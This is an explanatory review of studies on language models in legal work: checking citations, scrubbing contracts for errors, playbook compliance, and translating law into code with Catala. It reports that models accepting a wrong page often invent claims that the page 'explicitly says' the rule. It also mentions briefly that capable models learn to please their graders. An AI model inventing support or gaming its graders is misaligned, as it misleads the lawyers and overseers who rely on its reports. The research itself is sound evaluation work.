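In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) measured how well language models detect unsupported citations. The study used two existing collections, one of US court opinions and one of briefs to the Supreme Court. It excluded citations to statutes, citations that trace a case's history, and citations for background or contrast, many of which begin with signals such as "see" or "cf." That left about 2,060 citations from opinions and 440 from briefs that offer a case as direct support, so the study mostly avoids the difficulties with signals.

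Verma treated the original citations as correct and made wrong ones at three levels:

- Easy: a case from an unrelated document replaces the cited case.
- Medium: another case cited earlier in the same document replaces it, so the subject is often similar. The briefs lacked the earlier paragraphs needed for this.
- Hard: the case stays the same and only the page changes, for example from 500 U.S. at 105 to 500 U.S. at 112.

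The model received the paragraph with the citation marked, along with the text of the cited page, or the full decision if the citation gave no page. It had to answer yes or no and explain why. In a hard example it saw only the wrong page, so it did not have to search a long document.

Verma tested fourteen configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They caught 93% to 100% of the easy errors, but 37% to 61% of the hard ones in court opinions and 52% to 83% of the hard ones in briefs. The table shows five of the fourteen. "False flags" are the share of correct citations that the model rejected.

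| Model | Easy, opinions | Medium, opinions | Hard, opinions | False flags, opinions | Hard, briefs | False flags, briefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 91.6% | 60.6% | 34.9% | 79.6% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5 | 99.6% | 87.5% | 55.5% | 11.6% | 77.0% | 14.4% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 99.8% | 90.3% | 59.8% | 13.1% | 82.0% | 14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 81.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% | 54.0% | 5.4% |
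| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 88.5% | 56.3% | 11.0% | 82.7% | 11.9% |

GPT-4o had the highest recall on wrong pages in opinions, mainly because it rejected so many citations, including a third of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the fewest false alarms but missed the most errors. With extended reasoning on, GPT-5.4 caught more errors and raised fewer false alarms. In opinions, its recall on wrong pages rose from 48.5% to 59.8%, and its false alarm rate fell from 15.6% to 13.1%.

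### Why the models accept the wrong page

Verma read the explanations that GPT-5 gave when it accepted a wrong page. In one example, an opinion quotes a case about Donald Trump's casino bonds for the rule that courts must analyse statements "in context". The rule is on page 364, but Verma changed the citation to page 371, which describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted page 371 and wrote that the case "explicitly says" something similar, but the words it gave do not appear on that page.

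About two-thirds of the missed errors came with an explanation of this kind. Two pages of one decision usually concern the same dispute and often the same legal doctrine, and Verma concludes that the models treat this overlap in topic as support. The invented explanations are themselves dangerous, because a lawyer who reads that a page "expressly states" the rule has little reason to check the page.

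An ordinary text search would have caught many of these misses. Most of the hard examples contain a direct quotation, and in 92% of the ones that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words were nowhere on the cited page. A checker should therefore run a text search first and use a model judge only for what the search cannot settle, such as paraphrases.

Verma also tried a stricter prompt, telling the model to look for the quoted words, judge only the page it was given, and never claim that a page "expressly states" something without finding the words or a close paraphrase. Recall on wrong pages rose by 10 to 28 percentage points in opinions and by 7 to 36 in briefs. But false flags also rose, by 1 to 25 points, and Verma concludes that the prompt made the models more likely to flag any page, but no better at telling wrong pages from correct ones.

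That is true of most of the models, but not of Claude Opus 4.6. In opinions, its recall rose from 36.5% to 51.5%, while its false flags rose only from 4.1% to 5.1%. Recall grew proportionally more than false flags, so a larger share of its flags would be right.

### How far to trust these figures

The errors are artificial. A wrong page number is less serious than a misstated holding, because the case still supports the claim. It is unclear which is harder to detect, and Verma notes that the AI agents in Liu and colleagues' test were weakest on both kinds of error. Verma suggests that replacing the cited decision with a case it distinguishes or criticises may be harder to detect than a wrong page number. The small trial in the study's appendix doesn't support this, since the models caught 68% to 100% of such swaps.

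Three legal analysts with litigation experience checked whether the altered citations were unsupported. They labelled samples of only 23 citations per dataset, including 10 that all three labelled. On average they agreed with the expected answer 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs, though one analyst agreed only 70% of the time for briefs. Some altered pages may support the claim by chance, in which case the study counts a correct acceptance as a miss. The study also lists seven of the ten shared citations from briefs as medium errors, although by its own description the briefs have no medium level, so it is hard to tell how many wrong pages in briefs the analysts checked.

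Larger samples would take experts a long time to label. Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate 125 to 250 hours for a set of 250 legal questions with three answers each.

The figures for briefs also come from a small sample, since the collection has only 145 citations with page numbers. All fourteen configurations use models older than the best ones available in late 2026, which may do better.

### Later tests of misstated holdings

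Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, tested errors closer to a misstated holding. Lawyers often follow a citation with a short description in brackets, such as "(holding that a threat is a bail-qualifying offense)". The researchers had a language model write accurate descriptions of 85 recent decisions by New York's highest court, then alter them. Some altered versions contradict the decision, for example by reversing the outcome or crediting the majority's ruling to the dissent. Others add something not in the decision, such as an extra precedent or the length of a sentence. The full set has 3,396 descriptions.

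Seven models each read the whole decision and labelled every description as supported, contradicted or not found. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 97% of the time. The researchers had also used it to collect sample descriptions from real briefs, and it appears to have written the test items, which may have raised its score.

On average, the seven models accepted as supported 4.3% of the descriptions that contradicted the source and 15.4% of those that added something the source doesn't say. Claims the source doesn't address are therefore harder to catch than claims it contradicts. This fits Verma's finding, since a wrong page is usually on topic but doesn't address the claim. Among the contradictions, the models had the most trouble with descriptions that swapped the majority and the dissent, averaging 86% accuracy on them.

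Some of the models' mistakes came from their prior knowledge of the law. In one description, an appeal involved "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision mentions only the section number of the New York traffic law that covers this offence. Most of the models accepted the description, which the benchmark counts as an error because the words are not in the decision. Under Taranukhin and Shwartz's labels, the decision might well count as inferential support for the description. A checker that requires strict entailment would flag the description, and many lawyers would call that a false alarm.

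In a later study, Demir tested what models do when the right answer is missing. Each of the 5,314 questions shows a passage from a court opinion with the description of a cited case removed, and the model must pick the right description from a list or answer "none of these". In 1,670 of the questions, Demir replaced the right description with a similar one from another case. Six language models picked a wrong description in 38% to 86% of these 1,670 questions. They were mostly small, cheap models running with little or no reasoning, so stronger models might answer "none of these" more often.

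Demir reduced wrong answers from 18.4% to 9.4% of all questions by accepting an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash only when a second model, built to return probabilities instead of text, chose the same option. This also made more work for people, because the share of questions sent for review even though the right description was on the list rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

### A brief with 60 citations

Suppose a brief contains 60 citations, 3 of which do not support the text. The 3 is an assumption, not a measured rate. With Verma's figures for wrong pages in court opinions, a checker built on GPT-5.4 with reasoning would on average flag 3 × 0.598 = 1.8 of the bad citations and 57 × 0.131 = 7.5 of the good ones. The table gives the same calculation for Claude Opus 4.6 and for the stricter prompt.

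| Checker | Flags | Real errors flagged | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 9.3 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| The same, stricter prompt | 13.3 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.4 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| The same, stricter prompt | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A reviewer who uses GPT-5.4 with the ordinary prompt would open about nine flagged passages and find that seven are fine. With Claude Opus 4.6, the reviewer would open only three or four, but about two of the three errors would stay in the brief. If the reviewer reads only the flagged passages and the checker's misses are independent, the chance of finding all three errors is about 21% with GPT-5.4 and 5% with Opus.

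An unflagged citation is only slightly more likely to be correct than the average citation. Before the check, 1 citation in 20 is wrong, compared with about 1 in 42 of those GPT-5.4 passes and about 1 in 30 of those Opus passes. The flags are a good guide to which citations to read first, but the rest still need to be read.

Which checker is better depends on how much worse it is to miss an error than to look unnecessarily at a good citation. Demir knows of no measurement of this ratio for legal research. In this example, GPT-5.4 is the better checker if a missed error is more than about 7 times as bad as an unnecessary look. Above about 41 times, reading all 60 passages is better, assuming a careful reader would catch all three errors. The ratio is probably above 41 for many court filings, because an unnecessary look takes a few minutes, while a court that finds a misrepresented case may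 fine the lawyer.

The results also depend on the kind of document and the kind of error. Verma's figures for briefs are better. Using them, GPT-5.4 would raise about 11 flags and miss 0.5 errors on average, while Opus would raise about 5 and miss 1.4. If the three bad citations pointed to unrelated cases, either checker would probably catch them all.

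## Checking a contract for internal consistency and missing terms

Checking a brief requires access to the outside sources it relies on, but a program can find many drafting errors in a contract from the document alone. The contract itself supplies most of what the program checks against, including defined terms, clause numbers and dates. To find a missing term, the program also needs a list of what the contract should contain.

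This short invented contract, for hosting a clinic's appointment system, has two errors in it:

> Harrow Clinics Ltd (the "Customer") and Pell Software Ltd (the "Supplier") agree as follows.
>
> 1\. "Services" means hosting the Customer's appointment system. "Fees" means £120,000.
>
> 2\. This agreement runs from 1 January to 31 December 2027 (the "Term").
>
> 3\. The Customer shall pay the Fees in four instalments of £35,000, on the last day of March, June, September and December 2027.
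>
> 4\. The Supplier shall provide the Services throughout the Term and repair any fault within two working days.
>
> 5\. Neither party's liability for a claim shall exceed the Fees paid in the three months before the claim arose.
>
> 6\. Clause 5 does not limit the Customer's duty to pay under clause 3.
>
> 7\. English law governs this agreement.
>
> Signed for Harrow Clinics Ltd. Signed for Pell Software Ltd.

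### Checks that need only the document

A program can start by listing the defined terms. The contract defines five terms, each only once, and uses each at least once. The cross-references in clause 6 point to clauses that exist. The payment dates fall within the Term, and the signature blocks have the same two names as the opening line.

Four instalments of £35,000 come to £140,000, but clause 1 sets the Fees at £120,000. The program can flag the conflict but cannot determine which figure is wrong, because that depends on what the parties agreed. A model that rewrites the contract in response to the flag could make the figures match and still get the price wrong. If the lawyers confirm £120,000, they can change each instalment to £30,000.

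A cross-reference can also point to the wrong clause. If someone inserts a new clause after clause 2 and forgets to update the references, "clause 5" will point to the Supplier's duty to repair faults. A check that only confirms that clause 5 exists will miss this error.

Lawyers call this final check "scrubbing", and several companies sell software for it. Spellbook's *Introducing Proofread* (2026) describes a tool that looks for undefined terms, unused definitions and broken cross-references. Spellbook also reports that more than 60% of contracts filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) contain drafting errors, though it has a commercial interest in that finding.

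Language models are surprisingly weak at scrubbing contracts, which means checking them for errors such as misused terms, incorrect references and inconsistent wording. Experienced lawyers wrote contracts containing such errors for the benchmark *ContractScrub*. According to *Thomson* (2026), which uses the benchmark, it has 44 contracts and 3,014 items in nine categories. Only one frontier model found more than 60% of the errors, averaged over the categories, even though the errors can be identified from the contract alone.

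Some conflicts appear only when several clauses operate together. *Automated Consistency Analysis for Legal Contracts* (Khoja, Kölbl et al., 2025) gives an example from the sale of a company. The sale closes on day 28. The buyer then has 14 days to make a warranty claim, the seller has 28 days to fix the problem, and if that fails, the seller has another 14 days to pay damages, so payment can be due as late as day 84. Another clause ends all warranty claims 42 days after closing, on day 70, so a claim can expire before the seller has to pay.

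Their tool, ContractCheck, turns such clauses into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying all the formulas at once. It tests whether each claim can be carried out and whether the contract as a whole has any workable sequence of events. The researchers translated existing contracts by hand into standard blocks of text that the tool can read. The tool therefore checks the translation rather than the original contract, and a translation error can hide or create a conflict.

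### Checks against an outside list

The simplest outside standard is a list of required items. Lauritsen and Westermann (2025), in *In With the Old*, gave GPT-4o a list for a sale contract, including the buyer, seller, goods, price and date of sale. In one test text, the writer was selling a car to Reed Thomas, who would pick it up on 20 December 2024. The model asked which car, at what price, from whom and in what condition. It did not ask for the date of sale and used the pick-up date instead. The finished contract has an entry for every item on the list, but the date of sale may be wrong.

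Its questions covered every missing item in four of the five sale texts. For an employment contract, they covered every missing item in all five texts, but only one of the five corrected documents complied with the instructions. GPT-4o is an old model and five texts are very few, but the result is still a good reason to run the check again after the correction.

A list check can also pass a clause that is present but useless. Narayanan and Singh (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, give "This Agreement shall be governed by applicable law" as an example of bad drafting by AI. A search for a governing-law clause would find this one, even though it doesn't name any law. Thomson Reuters (2026) similarly says that a benchmark that tests for presence may give equal credit to an answer that merely states a legal standard and one that applies it to the facts.

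Some lists come from statutes. The US Truth in Lending Act, for example, requires lenders to tell consumers the annual percentage rate and the finance charge. A program can look for both and recalculate the rate from the payment schedule. It also has to check whether the Act covers the loan, since business loans are exempt.

Companies write their own lists, called playbooks, of preferred terms, acceptable fallbacks and wording to avoid. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) tested automated playbook checks on five real non-disclosure agreements. The playbook had 95 guidelines, which made 475 decisions in total, and the company's legal team verified the right answers.

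PolicyGuard first has a language model break each guideline into small true-or-false questions and a logical rule that combines the answers. One rule flags a contract that protects information disclosed orally without requiring anyone to confirm it in writing. For each new contract, the model determines whether the definition covers oral disclosures and whether the contract requires written confirmation. A solver then applies the rule. The table compares this method with asking GPT-4.1 directly whether each contract complies, with results averaged over the five contracts.

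| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 86.5% | – | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, asked directly | 75.8% | 31% | 68% |
| PolicyGuard with GPT-4.1 | 93.4% | 68% | 81% |

Most of the contract terms complied, so a checker that flagged nothing would have been right more often than GPT-4.1 was when asked directly. PolicyGuard was also more consistent, giving the same answer in all ten repeated runs for 97% of the decisions. But it missed about a fifth of the violations, and the results come from only one company's playbook.

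### An error that passes every check

The corrected Harrow contract would pass a typical check for required clauses, because it has parties, services, a price, a term, a limit on liability and a governing law. Suppose Harrow also has a playbook that requires any limit on liability to apply to both parties and to be tied to the fees. Clause 5 satisfies that too.

Harrow pays at the end of each quarter. If the system fails on 1 February and the clinic loses a week of appointments, Harrow will not have paid anything yet, so it can recover nothing under clause 5. Later in the year it could recover up to £30,000. A court might refuse to enforce such a low limit, but Harrow would have to sue to find out.

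### How well models find planted flaws

CLAUSE, a benchmark from Arizona State University, tests whether models can find flaws planted in real contracts. Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Better Call CLAUSE*, started from two public collections, CUAD (US commercial contracts) and ContractNLI (non-disclosure agreements). They prompted a language model to play a role such as compliance officer or legal editor, choose a suitable place in a contract and plant one of five types of flaw:

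- ambiguity, where vague wording leaves a term open to conflicting readings;
- omission, where the contract loses a term it needs;
- misaligned terminology, where the contract uses a defined term inconsistently or against its usual legal meaning;
- structural flaw, where a cross-reference or the order of clauses no longer works;
- inconsistency, where two parts of the contract cannot both hold.

Each type has one version that conflicts with the contract itself and another that conflicts with outside law, which makes ten categories. The model recorded the old and new wording, the location and an explanation. Gemini then reviewed each change alongside the related clauses or law, and the researchers kept only the ones it rated as strong contradictions. This produced 7,514 altered contracts with 23,955 flaws.

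A legal expert approved the categories, but three language-processing researchers checked individual flaws. They accepted 98.58% of their sample as meaningful contradictions. The paper describes the sample's size inconsistently, as 25% of the dataset and as 13,275 flaws, which would be 55% of it.

The easiest task was to say whether a contract contained any flaw at all. None of the four models tested (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B) answered correctly more than 56% of the time in any category. On CUAD, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "yes" for 90% to 96% of the flawed contracts (its recall), but its accuracy and its precision of about 49% imply that it also answered "yes" for about 95% of the unaltered ones, so it did about as well as a program that always answers "yes".

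Some of those "yes" answers may have been right. CUAD's contracts come from SEC filings, and if Spellbook's figure is roughly correct, many of the originals already had drafting errors.

Missing text was especially hard for the models to notice. In the non-disclosure agreements, three of the four models had their lowest recall on omissions that conflict with outside law. Model judges scored the models' explanations around 4 out of 5 for clarity but mostly below 3 for completeness. The best model named the right law less than 14% of the time. All four models are small or old by late 2026 standards, so these results are weak evidence about the best current models. *ContractScrub* provides better evidence that the difficulty has lasted.

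### Which clauses models draft badly

Narayanan and Singh looked at the clauses that models write themselves. They covered 22 types of clause, including confidentiality, indemnity (a promise to cover another party's losses), limits on liability and termination. For each type they wrote prompts aimed at 34 possible failures, in contracts with businesses, consumers and governments. The failures fall into eight families:

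- legal invalidity;
- breach of regulations;
- mismatch with the context;
- incompleteness;
- bad allocation of risk;
- internal inconsistency;
- ambiguous drafting;
- untrustworthy content, such as unsupported legal claims.

A check that uses only the document is designed to find internal inconsistency and can catch some ambiguity. A list of required terms helps detect incompleteness. Detecting the remaining families of problems mostly depends on information about the law, the deal or the facts.

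Four inexpensive models wrote 8,869 usable clauses. Three judges, separate instances of GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, rated each clause from 1 (ready to use) to 5 (dangerous) on nine dimensions. Each judge then ranked the judges' assessments without knowing whose they were, and the top-ranked assessment became the result. People reviewed about 10% of the outputs, including severe and unusual cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite also drafted clauses, but it had the smallest share rated ready to use, so there is no obvious sign that it favoured its own work.

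A clause's final risk level was its worst score on any of nine dimensions. A clause with eight scores of 1 and one of 4 averages about 1.3, but its risk level is 4. This rule keeps a good grammar score from offsetting an illegal term, but it also makes the result sensitive to a judge's mistakes. If each score had an independent 5% chance of being too high, about 37% of clauses would have at least one inflated score.

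The judges rated 24% of the clauses ready to use, 17% generally safe, 36% ambiguous or risky, and 23% problematic or possibly unenforceable (levels 4 and 5). Only seven clauses were rated level 5, the worst level. GPT-5.4 Nano did best, with 13% of its clauses at level 4 or 5, compared with 28% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

The most severe problems involved legal standards, which had an average risk of 3.43, followed by legal nuance at 3.35 and jurisdiction at 3.23. Limits on liability, indemnities and intellectual property were among the worst clause types. One draft capped a provider's liability at the fees paid but made no exception for fraud or breach of confidentiality. Clauses for consumer contracts carried more risk than those for businesses or governments, often because they shifted too much risk to the consumer.

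The models did best on fitting the scenario, coherence and formal drafting quality. Consistency checks test the last two, so they would pass many of the clauses that the judges considered risky. The exact rates are less certain because the study did not tie its prompts to one legal system, which makes "unenforceable" hard to judge, and did not measure agreement between raters.

### AI review against lawyers

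In April 2026 the legal AI company Ivo compared reviews of 19 real contracts by its own tool, by Anthropic's Claude for Word and by a lawyer from a large US firm. Three attorneys scored the reviews without knowing who or what had produced them. The lawyer averaged 4.56 out of 10, Ivo's tool 4.52 and Claude for Word, running Opus 4.6, 3.50. The lawyer needed about ten hours for all 19 contracts, while Ivo's tool took under three minutes per contract.

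Ivo ran the study itself, and one lawyer cannot represent the profession. The lawyer, a specialist at a leading firm, received less than half marks, which is perhaps the more interesting result. Either the judges were very strict or experienced lawyers disagree about what a good review should contain.

Other vendors have published tests that favour specialised tools. LegalOn's *The Contract Review Benchmark 2026* (2026) compared 11 AI systems on 21 guidelines and concluded that general-purpose AI gets the most important provisions wrong. LawSites' *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) covers an earlier drafting test in which specialised tools gave explicit risk warnings in 83% of high-risk outputs, general tools in 55%, and lawyers in none. The higher rate is an advantage if the warnings were sound, but a tool could also score 100% by warning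 about everything.

Negotiating a contract is harder for models than reviewing it once. micro1's *RedlineBench* simulates bargaining over a software contract in four alternating turns, with each side responding to the other's edits. Current models were worse than attorneys at choosing which issues to raise, exercising commercial judgement, and adapting their position from turn to turn. Claude Fable 5 edited most like attorneys, making shorter changes and replacing fewer whole blocks of text.

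### Why a consistent contract can still be a bad deal

A consistency check compares the parts of a contract with each other, and a list check compares the contract with requirements written in advance. Neither shows whether the contract is good for a party, which depends on what that party wants, what it could have got from the other side, and which disputes later arise. Two versions of the Harrow contract, one with a liability limit of £30,000 and one with £3 million, can be equally consistent. To choose between them, Harrow would need to know how much an outage would cost it and how much more Pell would charge for the higher limit.

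Whether a term is "missing" can depend on whose side the reader is on. Roy Choudhury and colleagues cite *Perini Corp. v. Greate Bay Hotel & Casino*, in which a construction contract had no waiver of consequential damages (indirect losses, such as lost profits). The omission benefited the casino but left the contractor liable for $14.5 million, more than twenty times its fee.

A playbook records what its owner wants. A contractor's playbook could require the waiver, and Harrow's could require that Pell's liability limit never fall below £500,000, which would catch clause 5. This works well for routine contracts with familiar risks, but someone must have foreseen the problem, and a fixed list of fallbacks cannot determine what to give up in a particular negotiation.

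Results from Japan suggest that having the aims written down makes a large difference. Shin (2026), in *XLaw-JP-27B*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the agreed terms of a deal and asked for a full contract. The drafts scored 0.978 out of 1 for carrying out those terms. When the model instead had to find a client's risks in a clause, it covered only 47.5% of the points on checklists drawn from official commentary. One such point was that a licensee's misuse of a trademark could lead to the cancellation of the owner's registration. Opus found that one, but the risk comes from Japanese trademark law, so no check of the contract's wording alone could reveal it. The gap between the two results is large, though Opus also graded both tasks, there were only six drafts, and a review may raise good points that the checklist lacks.

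The contract's text may also reveal more about the parties' aims than this argument assumes. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid a negotiated term in each of three real contracts and asked language models and lawyers to predict how the hidden term would resolve a dispute. The models were right 88% of the time and the lawyers 59%. A model could use the same ability to flag a term that does not fit the rest of the deal.

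Much of this success came from knowing what such contracts usually say, since the models were right 68% of the time when given only the contract's title. They did worse on unusual terms, at about 60%. For one contract, they correctly predicted in 84 runs that a tea company would have to pay for unwanted bottles, but none of those runs got the price right. The hidden clause based the price on current market prices or on material and storage costs, but most runs chose the ordinary contract price.

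More importantly, the models were predicting what the parties had written, which may have been a bad bargain. When Arbel and Hoffman rewrote the contracts to favour the other side, the predictions shifted toward that side too. A checker that looks for terms that don't fit the rest of the contract could therefore accept a harsh liability limit because the other terms are harsh too.

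## Turning legal rules into code that a machine can check

ContractCheck, the tool that found a warranty claim expiring before the seller had to pay, works only on clauses that someone has first translated into logic. Any program that applies a statute also needs the statute translated first. Translating ordinary language into code or logic that a machine can execute is called formalisation. Once a rule is formalised, a computer can apply it to any set of facts, and other programs can search it for gaps and contradictions. Neither step shows whether the code states the same rule as the law, which is harder to establish.

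### A deadline written in Catala

Statutes usually give a general rule first and the exceptions later, sometimes many pages later. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021), in *Catala*, introduced a programming language that follows this pattern. In Catala, the US appeal deadline from the earlier example would look roughly like this:

```
definition time_to_appeal equals 30 day

exception definition time_to_appeal
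  under condition federal_agency_is_party
  consequence equals 60 day
```

The word `exception` gives the second definition priority over the first. Behind the scenes, Catala turns the rule into a "default expression", ⟨e₁, …, eₙ | j :- c⟩, where the e's are the exceptions, j is the condition for the general rule and c is its result. The program looks at the exceptions first:

- If exactly one exception applies, the program returns its value.
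- If two or more apply, it returns "conflict".
- If none applies and j is true, it returns c.
- If none applies and j is false, it returns "empty".

All four results would occur if the 30-day rule covered only final judgments and a second exception gave prisoners 45 days.

| Case | Exceptions that apply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two companies, final judgment | None | 30 days |
| A company and a federal agency, final judgment | Agency | 60 days |
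| A prisoner and a federal agency, final judgment | Agency and prisoner | Conflict |
| Two companies, interim order | None | Empty |

In this example, the conflict reveals a real ambiguity, because the invented law doesn't specify which exception takes priority, and the empty result reveals a gap. But a programmer who forgot the word `exception` would also get a conflict, even if the law were clear. And if the law contains a vague phrase and the programmer picks one reading of it, the program runs without warning.

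Writing the code forces people to notice many of these choices. Merigoux and colleagues worked with lawyers on coding section 121 of the US tax code in Catala, a programming language for law. The section exempts some of the profit on a home that the seller has owned and lived in for two of the past five years. Catala has no built-in "year", so they had to find the regulation that sets it at 365 days. They also had to state explicitly that the two years of ownership and the two years of residence need not overlap. Four two-hour sessions covered about 15% of the section.

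Catala's designers used a proof assistant to prove that a central step in compiling Catala code into a runnable program preserves the code's meaning. The proof doesn't establish that the Catala code correctly represents the statute.

### The error in the French benefits simulator

The same researchers translated France's family benefits rules, which fill 27 articles of the Social Security Code as well as various decrees, into a program. On their test cases, its results matched those of the government's online simulator. The simulator didn't handle children in the care of social services, so the researchers turned to its source code, part of the open-source project OpenFisca. They found that it omitted article L755-12, which exempts families with one child in overseas territories from the income cap. OpenFisca fixed the error after they reported it.

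*Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) places this bug in the French benefits agency's production software, but the original paper reports it only in the simulator's code. The tests missed the bug, and people found it by inspecting the code.

### Heydari and Leowald's proposal

Heydari and Leowald cite the French case in support of a much larger idea, which is to train legal AI against a formal checker in the way that mathematical AI trains against a proof checker. Their argument has five steps:

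1. Reinforcement learning needs an external check on the model's answers. Human graders and model judges are noisy and costly, and a capable model learns to please them.
2. Part of the law is determinate. Deadlines, tax computations and eligibility rules leave no room for competing interpretations.
3. A language model can translate that part into code. The proposed language, λ_law, extends Catala with obligations, permissions, prohibitions and date arithmetic.
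4. A small deterministic program, the "kernel", can check the code without any help from a language model.
5. The kernel's verdicts can therefore supply the reward for training.

The kernel first checks that every operation applies to the right kind of object, which rules out errors such as adding a date to a sum of money. It then looks for inputs that produce a conflict or no result. Finally, it tests constraints with a solver. To prove that a tax bill can never be negative, for example, the kernel uses the solver to search for a case in which it is. If no such case exists, the constraint holds for every input.

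Heydari and Leowald offer two levels of guarantee. For determinate questions they promise "provable correctness", by which they mean that the result follows from the rules as formalised. For questions of judgement they guarantee the argument's structure, meaning that it covers every required step in the right order, with valid links between the steps.

One of their examples of the second level is the test for whether the US Congress may regulate an activity because of its effect on interstate commerce. The test has five factors, including whether the activity is economic. The model must mark each factor as supporting, opposing or neutral and write a justification, and the kernel confirms that all five have an entry. This check would catch a missing factor but not a foolish justification.

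The paper only describes a design. It reports no training run, and Heydari and Leowald say they have not compared their system with existing legal AI.

### How much of the law is determinate?

The argument's first step is slightly too strong, since Su and colleagues successfully trained a model using a model judge and reference answers. A formal check would still take less compute and be more consistent. The second step needs more attention.

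In 1961 the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but whether it covers bicycles, toy cars or a tank that serves as a war memorial is less clear. Hart called the clear cases the "core" of the rule and the doubtful ones its "penumbra". Philosophers use the term "open texture" for the way legal language leaves such doubtful cases. Programmers cannot remove them by writing better code, because the law has not settled them.

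Heydari and Leowald reply that the penumbra shrinks as courts decide cases. They draw on the philosopher John Horty, who treats a precedent as a ranking of reasons. Suppose a court has held that a moped is a vehicle because it is motorised and fast enough to endanger pedestrians, even though people ride it for fun. The court has ranked danger above recreation. A later court must count an equally dangerous motor scooter as a vehicle, but it must not count a child's tricycle as one, because nothing about the tricycle supports the ban. An ambulance raises a reason that no court has weighed, so the next court may decide either way, and its decision will add to the ranking.

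This describes well how common disputes become routine, but someone still has to say which reasons a new case presents, and the parties may disagree about whether a slow scooter is dangerous. Courts can also reopen a settled point. In *Stewart v. Dutra*, which Heydari and Leowald mention in a footnote, an appeals court relied on precedent to hold that a dredge was not a vessel, and the Supreme Court reversed. Heydari and Leowald also build λ_law from rules rather than ranked reasons, so Horty's ranking would need a separate translation.

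Even legal rules that look like arithmetic can be ambiguous. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, studied when Korean law counts a company as a small or medium enterprise, a status that brings tax and other benefits. The main tests are numerical limits on revenue and assets. When the limits changed in 2015, a transitional provision let companies that had qualified under the old rules keep the status until 31 March 2018, but denied them the usual three-year grace period for companies that outgrow the limits. Bae found no court decision or official interpretation that settles whether they lost the grace period for good or only until their transitional status ended.

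The two readings give different answers for 189 company-years (one company's status in one annual report). The companies' own statements fit the "for good" reading in 130 of them and the other reading in 59. A programmer has to choose one reading, and a kernel would accept either.

Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, found a similar split among language models. They asked nine models to formalise ten provisions of EU law, including Article 5 of the AI Act, which prohibits certain uses of AI. The models divided about evenly on whether Article 5 bans a system that uses biometric data to sort people by race for law enforcement. Legal commentators also disagree about this.

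### Can a model translate the law correctly?

For the third step, Heydari and Leowald write that experiments have established that such translation is feasible, citing a figure of 88.8% for French tax law. The figure comes from *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs* by Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025). They gave GPT-4.1 the text of 89 legal provisions, the definitions each one needed, and up to 16 examples of earlier translations. With 16 examples, 79 of the 89 outputs (88.8%) were grammatically valid Catala, compared with 2.2% without examples.

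Valid grammar is weak evidence that a program is correct, since a program with the wrong tax rate can be perfectly grammatical. The study's other scores measure how closely the output resembles a human translation, not whether it is correct. One output lost points because it had a rule end "on or before 30 April" where the human had written "before 1 May", which means the same thing. Others closely matched the human version but contained invented dates, because the right ones were missing from the text the model was given. Another left out an exception. Lorenzo and colleagues did not run the programs on test cases, and they do not claim that anyone could use the code as it is. They suggest it as a first draft for the lawyers and programmers who write Catala together.

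Later experiments provide much better evidence for this step. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best models in 2025 calculated less than a third of US federal tax returns correctly, even on a simplified set. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) instead had models translate 26 federal and state tax forms into code, with a separate function for each line the taxpayer must calculate. Their system runs the code on sample returns, finds the lines with wrong values, and asks the model to rewrite only those. They then tested the finished code on returns that accountants had prepared and the system had never seen.

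For the 2025 tax year, GPT-6 got 66% of returns completely right when it worked directly from the instructions with web search. When it translated the instructions into code, the code got 100% right, or 95% after a single attempt with no repairs. The percentages are consistent with 50 returns for the models working directly and 40 for the code, so the comparison may not be exact. Much of the difficulty in tax calculation apparently lies in carrying out long chains of steps, which a program does reliably.

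Tax forms are an easy kind of law to translate into code because the tax authority has already turned the statute into numbered lines for ordinary taxpayers. Han and colleagues chose forms partly because they need little interpretation. The 51 returns in the full test set exercise only about 73% of the branches in the code, so even a perfect score leaves about 27% untested.

To look beyond the test returns, they sampled 50 lines translated by Claude Opus 5.5 and used Claude Code to prove that each was equivalent to a reference version, or to find an input on which the two differed. It proved 43 equivalent. In six of the other seven, the model's translation was wrong. One translation never counted a spouse as over 65, because it looked for the label "SpouseDOB" when the label ended in a colon. In the seventh, the reference was wrong and gave some widowed taxpayers $400,000 instead of the $200,000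 in the instructions.

Bae's Korean study suggests that scoring a translation against an answer key can overstate its accuracy. When Gemini 3.8 Flash received exactly the provisions it needed, its programs agreed with Bae's hand-written version in 98.9% of cases, but with what the companies had reported in only 89.0%. Bae's version agreed with the companies' reports at about the same rate, 89.1%.

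Most of this gap may come from omitted rules and missing data rather than from misreading the law. In a sample of 60 disagreements, about 32% pointed to ownership tests that Bae's program leaves out, and 27% to grace periods that companies had used before the data began. Some companies may also have misreported their status. Grading the model only against Bae's reading would have missed the gap, because the model matched that reading almost perfectly.

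### What the kernel cannot see

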